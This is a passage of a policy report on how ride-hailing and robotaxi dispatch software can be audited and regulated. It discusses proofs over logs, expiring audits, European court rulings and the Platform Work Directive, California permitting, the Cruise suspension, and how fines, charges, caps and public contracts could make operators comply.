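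The amount of computing a proof takes also depends on the software. Proving that a program looked up a location's value in a table is much easier than proving the calculation of a deep network like Uber's.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof doesn't show that the log is accurate. If the operator recorded a free car as charging, or left out a rider's request, the proof would still be valid. Riders could catch some of this if the app gave each of them a receipt to check against the published fingerprint. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* says cryptocurrency exchanges can already do something like this by giving each customer a proof about their own balance. A car's true position is harder to check, though cameras or people on the street could confirm a few positions.

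A proof also doesn't make the objective a good one. Kroll and colleagues say that consistent rules can still be bad policy. For example, a program that never sent a car to one district would pass every check for procedural regularity. Ignoring an attribute such as race isn't enough either, because the program can still give low values to mostly Black neighborhoods. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. An audit of the program therefore needs to come with a test of results, such as the share of all requests picked up within ten minutes.

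### When an audit expires

An audit's findings apply to the version of the software that was tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year later, developers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025, and a third was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth kept its name but favored founders from elite universities only about four-fifths as much as before. Facchini recommends repeating audits when the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule, and recording which version produced each response.

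Ride-hailing had a similar case. Facchini cites a 2021 study by Mejia and Parker, who looked for discrimination by drivers after platforms changed what drivers could see about a request. Earlier studies had found bias when drivers received a request. Mejia and Parker no longer found it at that stage, but they did find it in cancellations after drivers had accepted, so an auditor who repeated only the old test would have missed it.

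Dispatch software changes faster than most. Uber retrains weekly, so a yearly audit would examine one version out of about 52. Lyft's location values change constantly, so a fingerprint of them would be out of date almost at once. The operator could commit separately to the parts that rarely change, such as the reward, the weights and the learning rule. Each time the values change, it could publish a new fingerprint and prove that the new values follow from the logged trips. With Lyft's kind of learning, that means proving a few simple calculations for each trip, like the one that moved a location's value from $40 to $40.80. Proving that a deep network was trained correctly is far harder. An undated summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the cost of zk-SNARKs for machine-learning training as prohibitive, though the cost may have fallen since.

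### What drivers have won in court

Drivers in Europe have used data protection law to demand explanations of how ride-hailing software treats them. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that a group of London drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know how the software matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of the requests, according to the legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). The companies had to tell drivers which factors the software considered and how much weight each carried overall, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that they could protect their secrets by giving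 partial information, and that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary.

The company writes the resulting document on request. A driver who is told that distance counts for more than ratings can't rerun the program to check.

The court also limited the right to decisions that software makes entirely on its own and that affect a person significantly. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The limit matters little for dispatch, because nobody approves a match made in seconds, but a great deal for dismissals. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber argued people reviewed its dismissals, but the court found the reviews merely symbolic.

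In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that, despite the earlier ruling, Uber still hadn't properly explained its dismissal of two drivers, one in the UK and one in Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the drivers' union ADCU.

Regulators have more power to punish. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings and for telling drivers too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers 2018 to 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. The collective claim filed in September challenges a broader use of the algorithm, in setting pay and allocating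 jobs for about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. According to Wang and Fielbaum, Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions, including those on pay and task pricing, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's own behavior affects the outcome. Platforms must explain the logic but need not disclose the formulas. Drivers would therefore get roughly the information the Amsterdam court ordered disclosed, without having to sue.

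The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an article by two Human Rights Watch staff. This could help with the expiry problem, because someone outside the company would learn that an old audit may no longer hold. Workers can also request human review of significant decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

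Each member state had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. Only four of the 27 did so in time, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Czech government had a draft and expected its main provisions to take effect in January 2027, according to Szabová (2026), *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*.

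The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in writing the directive into national law, but that takes years. Until a country has such a law, a driver there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

### When there is no driver to ask

All these rights belong to people who drive or have driven for a platform. Some apply only to employees, a status drivers may not have. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Dutch Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound (2026). A robotaxi has no driver to receive the list of parameters, contest a decision or join a consultation. Uber plans to run driverless cars in European cities including London and Zagreb, at first with human supervisors, so the directive may cover a shrinking share of trips just as it takes effect.

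Passengers could still try data protection law, since an operator that quotes a fare to an account holder handles personal data. But they would have to show that the software's decision affected them significantly, which is hard to argue over a few euros on one ride. And if the software leaves a neighborhood without idle cars, it may not have used any resident's personal data, in which case nobody there could demand an explanation.

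China instead requires some companies to file information about their algorithms. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation services, in force since March 2022, cover software that dispatches work as well as software that recommends videos. Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must file the algorithm's type, its use and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The duty applies with or without drivers, though it isn't clear that a robotaxi operator's dispatch software would meet the public opinion test. The regulator publishes a list of filings with short descriptions, from which residents can learn that an algorithm exists and roughly what it is for, but not how it weighs a long wait against a high fare.

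The same provisions require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns their jobs. In 2022, China's transport ministry also pressed ride-hailing companies to publish the maximum share of a fare they would keep and to show drivers the share taken from each order. Drivers can check that share against a receipt without seeing any code, whereas Uber's British drivers get only a weekly average. This kind of disclosure doesn't apply to driverless fleets, which have no drivers to take a commission from.

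## What would make an operator comply?

An audit can show that an operator's software neglects a district, but nothing changes unless a public body can make that neglect unprofitable. In the United States, the cities that see the problem usually lack that power.

### Who has the power

NACTO, an association of city transportation officials, describes three situations a city may be in. In Florida and Texas, among other states, state law bars cities from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or service. In California, the state runs the permit system and cities can only comment. In states such as Washington and Illinois, the rules are still forming and will probably leave cities some authority. Under Texas law, Dallas couldn't order Waymo or Tesla to serve its poorer districts, even if it proved that the companies were neglecting those districts.

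A city in any of these situations can still write parking tickets, decide who may use the curb, and use zoning to control where robotaxis park and charge overnight. Zoning may matter more than it seems, because riders near a depot tend to get quicker pickups. But a city that refused a depot in order to get better service elsewhere would probably be sued for using zoning to regulate robotaxis.

Congress may take away some of the power that states and cities still have. The bill that got furthest, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed the House in 2017 and stalled in the Senate. It would have stopped states and cities from making their own rules on the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles, but let them keep control of registration, insurance and traffic law. A House subcommittee took up a new version in January 2026, but no version appears to have become law by early December. It's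 debatable whether such a law would block a service floor, such as a limit on waiting times. The limit doesn't regulate how a car drives, but an operator could argue that dispatch software is part of the vehicle's performance.

### What a California permit tests

Waymo's latest expansion in California shows how narrow a permit review can be. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the larger territory in November 2025. Waymo filed with the CPUC in January, and CPUC staff approved the expansion on August 14, 2026. The new territory includes Sacramento and San Diego (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*).

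Staff handled the request as a Tier 2 advice letter, a filing on which they decide only whether a proposal fits what the commissioners have already authorized. Anyone may protest on six listed grounds, such as errors in the company's data. Objections to policy don't count if the request follows the commission's existing rules.

San Diego's transit agency, which also regulates taxis there, protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade. Its taxi advisory committee asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to refuse Waymo's request. Waymo replied that neither the agency nor the committee had found fault with its passenger safety plan, and that the CPUC had already refused to give cities a veto. CPUC staff treated these objections, and the agency's call for local control, as outside the scope of their review.

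Staff questioned Waymo closely about safety. In May, five months after the San Francisco blackout, they asked for more information on how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during a major disruption. They could have questioned it just as closely about waits in poorer districts if the commissioners had made those waits a condition of the permit.

One of the six grounds for protest is that a request is "unjust, unreasonable, or discriminatory". A city with good evidence of longer waits in poor neighborhoods could try protesting on that ground. But such a protest can't reopen an earlier commission order, and Waymo would surely argue that the city was trying to do so.

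Going to court hasn't worked either. San Francisco challenged the CPUC's 2023 decision to let Waymo charge for driverless rides. In a filing published by SFMTA, the city argued that the commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents of driverless cars interfering with city streets and had neither investigated them nor limited the service. An appeals court upheld the permit because Waymo's application met the requirements the CPUC had set beforehand, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion in Issuing a Driverless AV Deployment*. A city that wants service quality to count therefore has to get those requirements changed.

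### The rulemaking

The CPUC can change them in its current robotaxi rulemaking (R.25-08-013). In 2020 it promised a later proceeding to study the operators' data and revise its rules. Its September 2026 draft decision doesn't cover fares or which neighborhoods get service. The only question left in the first phase is whether robotaxis may carry unaccompanied minors. It is unclear whether later phases will cover fares or service equity.

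When the DMV suspends a robotaxi permit, the CPUC's permission lapses too, but the CPUC's rules were unclear about how an operator gets it back. Waymo wanted staff to be able to restore it. San Francisco's transportation agency and airport wanted the commissioners to decide in most cases, and several union locals wanted local governments to approve as well. The CPUC's draft sided mostly with Waymo. Staff could restore the permission once the operator showed it had fixed the problem, though they could pass hard cases to the commissioners. Cities got more of what they wanted on transparency. The draft required operators in two more of the permit programs to publish a map of where their cars can drive, along with the hours, road types, weather and speeds. Tesla had objected that these are trade secrets.

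The commissioners seem to have adopted at least the airport part of the draft in early December. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports a 5–0 vote in which the commission dropped its own approval step for airport rides. The September draft had required driverless operators to wait for written staff approval. An AI-generated Chinese news item, *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), similarly describes a December decision under which a permit holder needs only the airport's consent and an email to the CPUC. Neither report establishes what happened to the rest of the draft.

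According to the same item, Tesla isn't on the CPUC's list of robotaxi permit holders. Tesla's Bay Area cars carry human safety drivers, so the state treats the service as an ordinary charter business, like a limousine company. A service floor written into robotaxi permits wouldn't cover that service.

Airports can refuse to let robotaxis pick up passengers, which most cities can't do. San Francisco couldn't stop Waymo from running on its streets, but it owns its airport, so it can set terms for some of the most valuable trips in the region. It could, for instance, require Waymo to report wait times by neighborhood as a condition of airport access, unless a court found that the condition had too little to do with the airport.

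### Losing the road

The strongest recent action against an operator was the DMV's freeway ban on Waymo, which took effect on November 11, 2026. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrective measures hadn't stopped Waymo's incursions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another incident involved highway patrol cars on Highway 280. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

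The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused freeway rides in other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Miami and Austin can't regulate robotaxis, yet the order changed service there within days. San Diego's transportation officials renewed their call for local control after the ban and an incident at a trolley station, according to Murga (2026) in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

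The DMV's new rules let it restrict an operator's fleet size, location, speed or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit, according to Sierra Daily News. A narrow restriction is a more believable threat than a shutdown, which would also take the service away from every rider. But the DMV can impose one only when public safety requires it, so it couldn't order an operator to send more cars to a neglected district.

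Cruise, which was owned by General Motors and was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost its robotaxi business. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire truck, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

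Cruise met with the DMV the next day. The DMV said it saw video only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had meant to show the video without explaining it, that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging.

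On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It gave several reasons, including that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The fines came later:

| Body | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Misleading the commission about the crash |
| Federal car-safety regulator (NHTSA) | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
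| US Justice Department | $500,000 | A false report to federal investigators |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business. Cruise never regained its position in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition. Losing the permit mattered far more than the fines, though it's impossible to tell how much of the punishment was for the crash and how much was for failing to disclose the dragging.

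The CPUC's case against Cruise is the most useful precedent for dispatch because it was about what the company had told the commission. If an operator had to report its failed requests by neighborhood and falsified the numbers, the CPUC could bring the same kind of case, even without a rule on service quality. But the CPUC would first have to find out, and in Cruise's case the DMV needed another agency to tell it.

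### How large a fine has to be

Suppose that a breach, such as quietly refusing distant pickups, is worth $200,000 a month to an operator, and the regulator catches it one month in ten. On average the operator pays a tenth of the fine each month, so breaking the rule is profitable unless the fine exceeds $2 million. If *G* is the monthly gain and *p* is the chance of detection in a month, the fine has to satisfy:

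$$F > \frac{G}{p}$$

Better auditing lowers the fine needed. If the breach affects 1% of requests, and an auditor checks a random sample of them each month, the numbers are:

| Requests checked each month | Chance of catching the breach | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $2.1 million |
| 100 | 63% | $315,000 |
| 300 | 95% | $210,000 |

Checking 290 more requests therefore has the same effect as raising the fine tenfold. It is probably easier, since legislatures often cap penalties and companies fight large ones in court. The calculation assumes that the operator stops when caught and starts again with a clean record. If the regulator can also examine past logs, it can charge $200,000 for every month the breach lasted. The operator then gains only the use of the money until it is caught, so a modest extra penalty would be enough to deter it.

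The regulator also needs to know how much the operator gains from a breach, which it can estimate from the shadow price. In the two-zone example, keeping the average wait in the quiet zone at six minutes cost the operator less than $5 an hour in lost business, or at most about $3,650 a month. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a fine of $36,500 would make complying cheaper than breaching. If demand rose and the operator had to buy cars to meet the limit, the fine would have to rise too.

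Real fines on robotaxis have been much smaller. Waymo's cars got 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, worth about $65,000, according to city records reported by the *Washington Post*. That is around $110 a ticket, or five or six average fares, so an operator can simply pay the fines and keep stopping where it likes.

A California law passed this fall, SB 1246, goes further. It lets local authorities fine an operator up to $10,000 when one of its cars blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and it requires operators to provide better support for stuck cars, starting in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the blackout, which might have drawn a fine, but a 29-minute delay would not. Suppose a standby crew costs $60,000 a month and prevents two such blockages in that time. The operator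 would avoid at most $20,000 in fines, so the fines alone wouldn't justify hiring the crew. The requirement to provide support will probably do more to prevent blockages than the fine.

A suspension costs much more. At about 357,000 rides a week and $20 a ride, Waymo takes in roughly $1 million a day in California, so a two-day suspension would cost it about $2 million in revenue and leave about 100,000 trips unserved. Operators know that regulators are unlikely to suspend service over long waits in one district.

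### Charges, floors and subsidies

A charge avoids the problem of detection if the regulator can count what it charges for. Most existing charges are per trip, and trips are easy to count. In January 2020, Chicago raised its charge on solo rides to $3 for trips to or from downtown at busy times and $1.25 for other trips, with lower rates for shared rides. The pandemic arrived two months later, so the effect on traffic is hard to determine. New York has charged $1.50 for each app-based ride in the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025, on top of its older fees.

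If California had instead charged a hypothetical 25 cents for each empty mile, Waymo would have paid about $4 million there last quarter, or 98 cents a ride. A flat charge of 98 cents a ride would have raised the same amount. But if Waymo halved its empty miles, the mileage charge would fall to 49 cents a ride, while the flat charge would stay the same. California already collects the mileage figures it would need, though it would have to audit them more carefully once money depended on them.

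Charges could also pay for oversight. NACTO notes that cities without such fees pay for their robotaxi work from general funds, by pulling staff off other projects. A one-cent charge on each Waymo ride in California would raise about $186,000 a year, enough for 18 of the $10,000 tests that compare wait times in two neighborhoods.

A service floor makes the operator pay the cost of low demand, while a subsidy shifts that cost to the public. In the earlier example of a busy and a quiet district, idle cars added 63 cents to the cost of each ride in the busy district and $2.50 in the quiet one. A subsidy of about $1.87 a ride would remove the quiet district's disadvantage. A charge of 47 cents on each ride in the busy district, which has four times as many rides, would fund it.

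Since 2019, Uber and Lyft have owed ten cents on each ride to California's Access for All fund, which supports wheelchair-accessible service. A company can keep some of that money if it spends it on accessible service and meets benchmarks for how fast the vehicles arrive, which vary by county. Otherwise the money goes to other providers. The fee applies to transportation network companies, and the CPUC doesn't classify robotaxi operators that way, so Waymo apparently owes nothing.

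The charge is also small. At ten cents a ride, Waymo would pay about $1.9 million a year. If an accessible van costs $60 an hour to run (an invented figure), that would keep three or four vans in service around the clock for the whole state. An operator would probably pay the charge rather than buy dozens of ramp-equipped cars to avoid it. The charge would have to be several times higher to subsidize enough accessible cars to reach most riders within 15 minutes.

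Subsidies can also cost more than planned, because the total grows with every ride, while a full bus costs about the same to run as an empty one. Innisfil, a town north of Toronto, decided in 2017 to subsidize Uber rides instead of running buses. So many people used the service that in 2019 the town raised fares by a dollar and limited each rider to 30 subsidized trips a month.

### Limits on the number of cars

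A fleet cap is easy to enforce because inspectors only have to count cars. New York adopted one for ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, but its effect on wait times is hard to separate from that of the pay rule.

A cap hurts riders at busy times. In the invented 25-square-mile zone, 97 cars could complete at most about 264 rides an hour, while 80 cars could complete at most 213. A cap also wouldn't make the operator send any of those 80 cars to a quiet district. If anything, the operator would keep them where fares are highest.

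Caps also make permits valuable. New York's taxi medallions, the licenses that limited the number of cabs, sold for more than $1 million each at their peak in 2014. A robotaxi cap set while one company runs nearly all the cars would protect that company from newcomers. A limit on empty miles at busy hours would address traffic more directly and let the operator add cars on a rainy evening.

### Contracts and public ownership

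A city that buys rides can choose what the fleet optimizes even if it has no power to regulate the operator. Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, pays the transit software company Via to run Chandler Flex, a public on-demand shared ride service. In September 2025, Via and Waymo announced that Waymo's cars would join the service. Via's software assigns the trips, so the city can write the wait times and coverage it wants into its contract with Via. If Via falls short, the city can withhold payment or hire another company without proving a violation in court.

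The contract covers only the rides the city pays for. Waymo dispatches its other cars in the area by its own objective, and when it rains it may want to use the contracted cars for its own rides. A contract therefore has to specify how many cars stay in the public service at busy times. Having more than one possible supplier also helps, but few cities do now.

Public ownership would go further. Jacksonville's transit authority has run its own autonomous vans on a short downtown route since 2025, with attendants on board. California's new DMV rules allow public bodies and universities to run autonomous transit vehicles weighing up to 14,001 pounds, according to Sierra Daily News. Both are far from a citywide robotaxi service, and a public agency would still need a supplier for the driving technology.

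Ownership also doesn't settle what the software should maximize. An agency that wanted the shortest average wait would put ten cars in the busy zone and two in the quiet one, as a private operator might, so it would need a service floor as much as Waymo does. Ownership would let the agency change the objective without a fight over trade secrets, and voters could hold elected officials responsible. But the agency would answer to a city council, whose members may want more cars in their own districts regardless of need.

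### Open entry or a regulated utility

Operators and their free-market supporters argue that most of this would delay a useful service. Steven Greenhut of the free-market R Street Institute welcomed the August approval in *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026) and complained that California's permitting is slow and bureaucratic. His complaint has some support, since almost nine months passed between the DMV's approval and the CPUC's, and staff ended up approving the expansion.

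Waymo's objection to local control is also reasonable. A ride from San Francisco to San Jose passes through more than a dozen cities, and a different service rule in each would be hard to follow. A single state rule would avoid that problem, so the objection is a weak argument against having any rule. City agencies respond that they deal with the blocked trolley tracks and wait on the phone when a car stalls, but can't make the company do better. Letting cities impose fines under a single state standard, as in SB 1246, would partly address both concerns.

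Rules can also hurt competition, which is a more serious problem for service floors than delay. In the two-zone example, keeping waits to six minutes takes four idle cars in each zone, however many riders the operator has. The incumbent, with 100 requests an hour, already has 12 idle cars. A newcomer with ten requests an hour would need eight. If an idle car costs $10 an hour, idle cars would cost the newcomer $8 a ride and the incumbent $1.20, so the floor would protect the incumbent it was meant to control. A state could avoid this by applying the floor only above a certain fleet size and having smaller operators pay into a service fund instead.

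Uber's 2026 policy paper offers another way to cover quiet districts. In the mixed networks Uber favors, human drivers can take trips the robotaxis don't, and a service floor could apply to the whole network. This might well work, since human drivers can reach almost any address. But it would make every robotaxi company more dependent on networks like Uber's, and it relies on drivers being willing to work in low-paying districts like Chicago's South Side.

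Smith and Wansley, the law professors who proposed rider-neutral fares, would let any safe operator enter the market and keep utility-style fare regulation as a threat. Unlike a cap, this wouldn't protect incumbents, and regulators wouldn't have to guess the right fare while the market is still changing. But large fleets get both shorter pickups and higher utilization, so one company may still come to dominate.

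The threat also has to be believable. Setting fares takes a statute, staff, and records of what rides cost to provide and what riders paid. The CPUC apparently doesn't collect data on robotaxi fares, so it couldn't tell whether a dominant operator had begun to raise them. It would have to start collecting fare and cost data while several companies still compete, so that it could later compare a monopolist's prices with those from that period.
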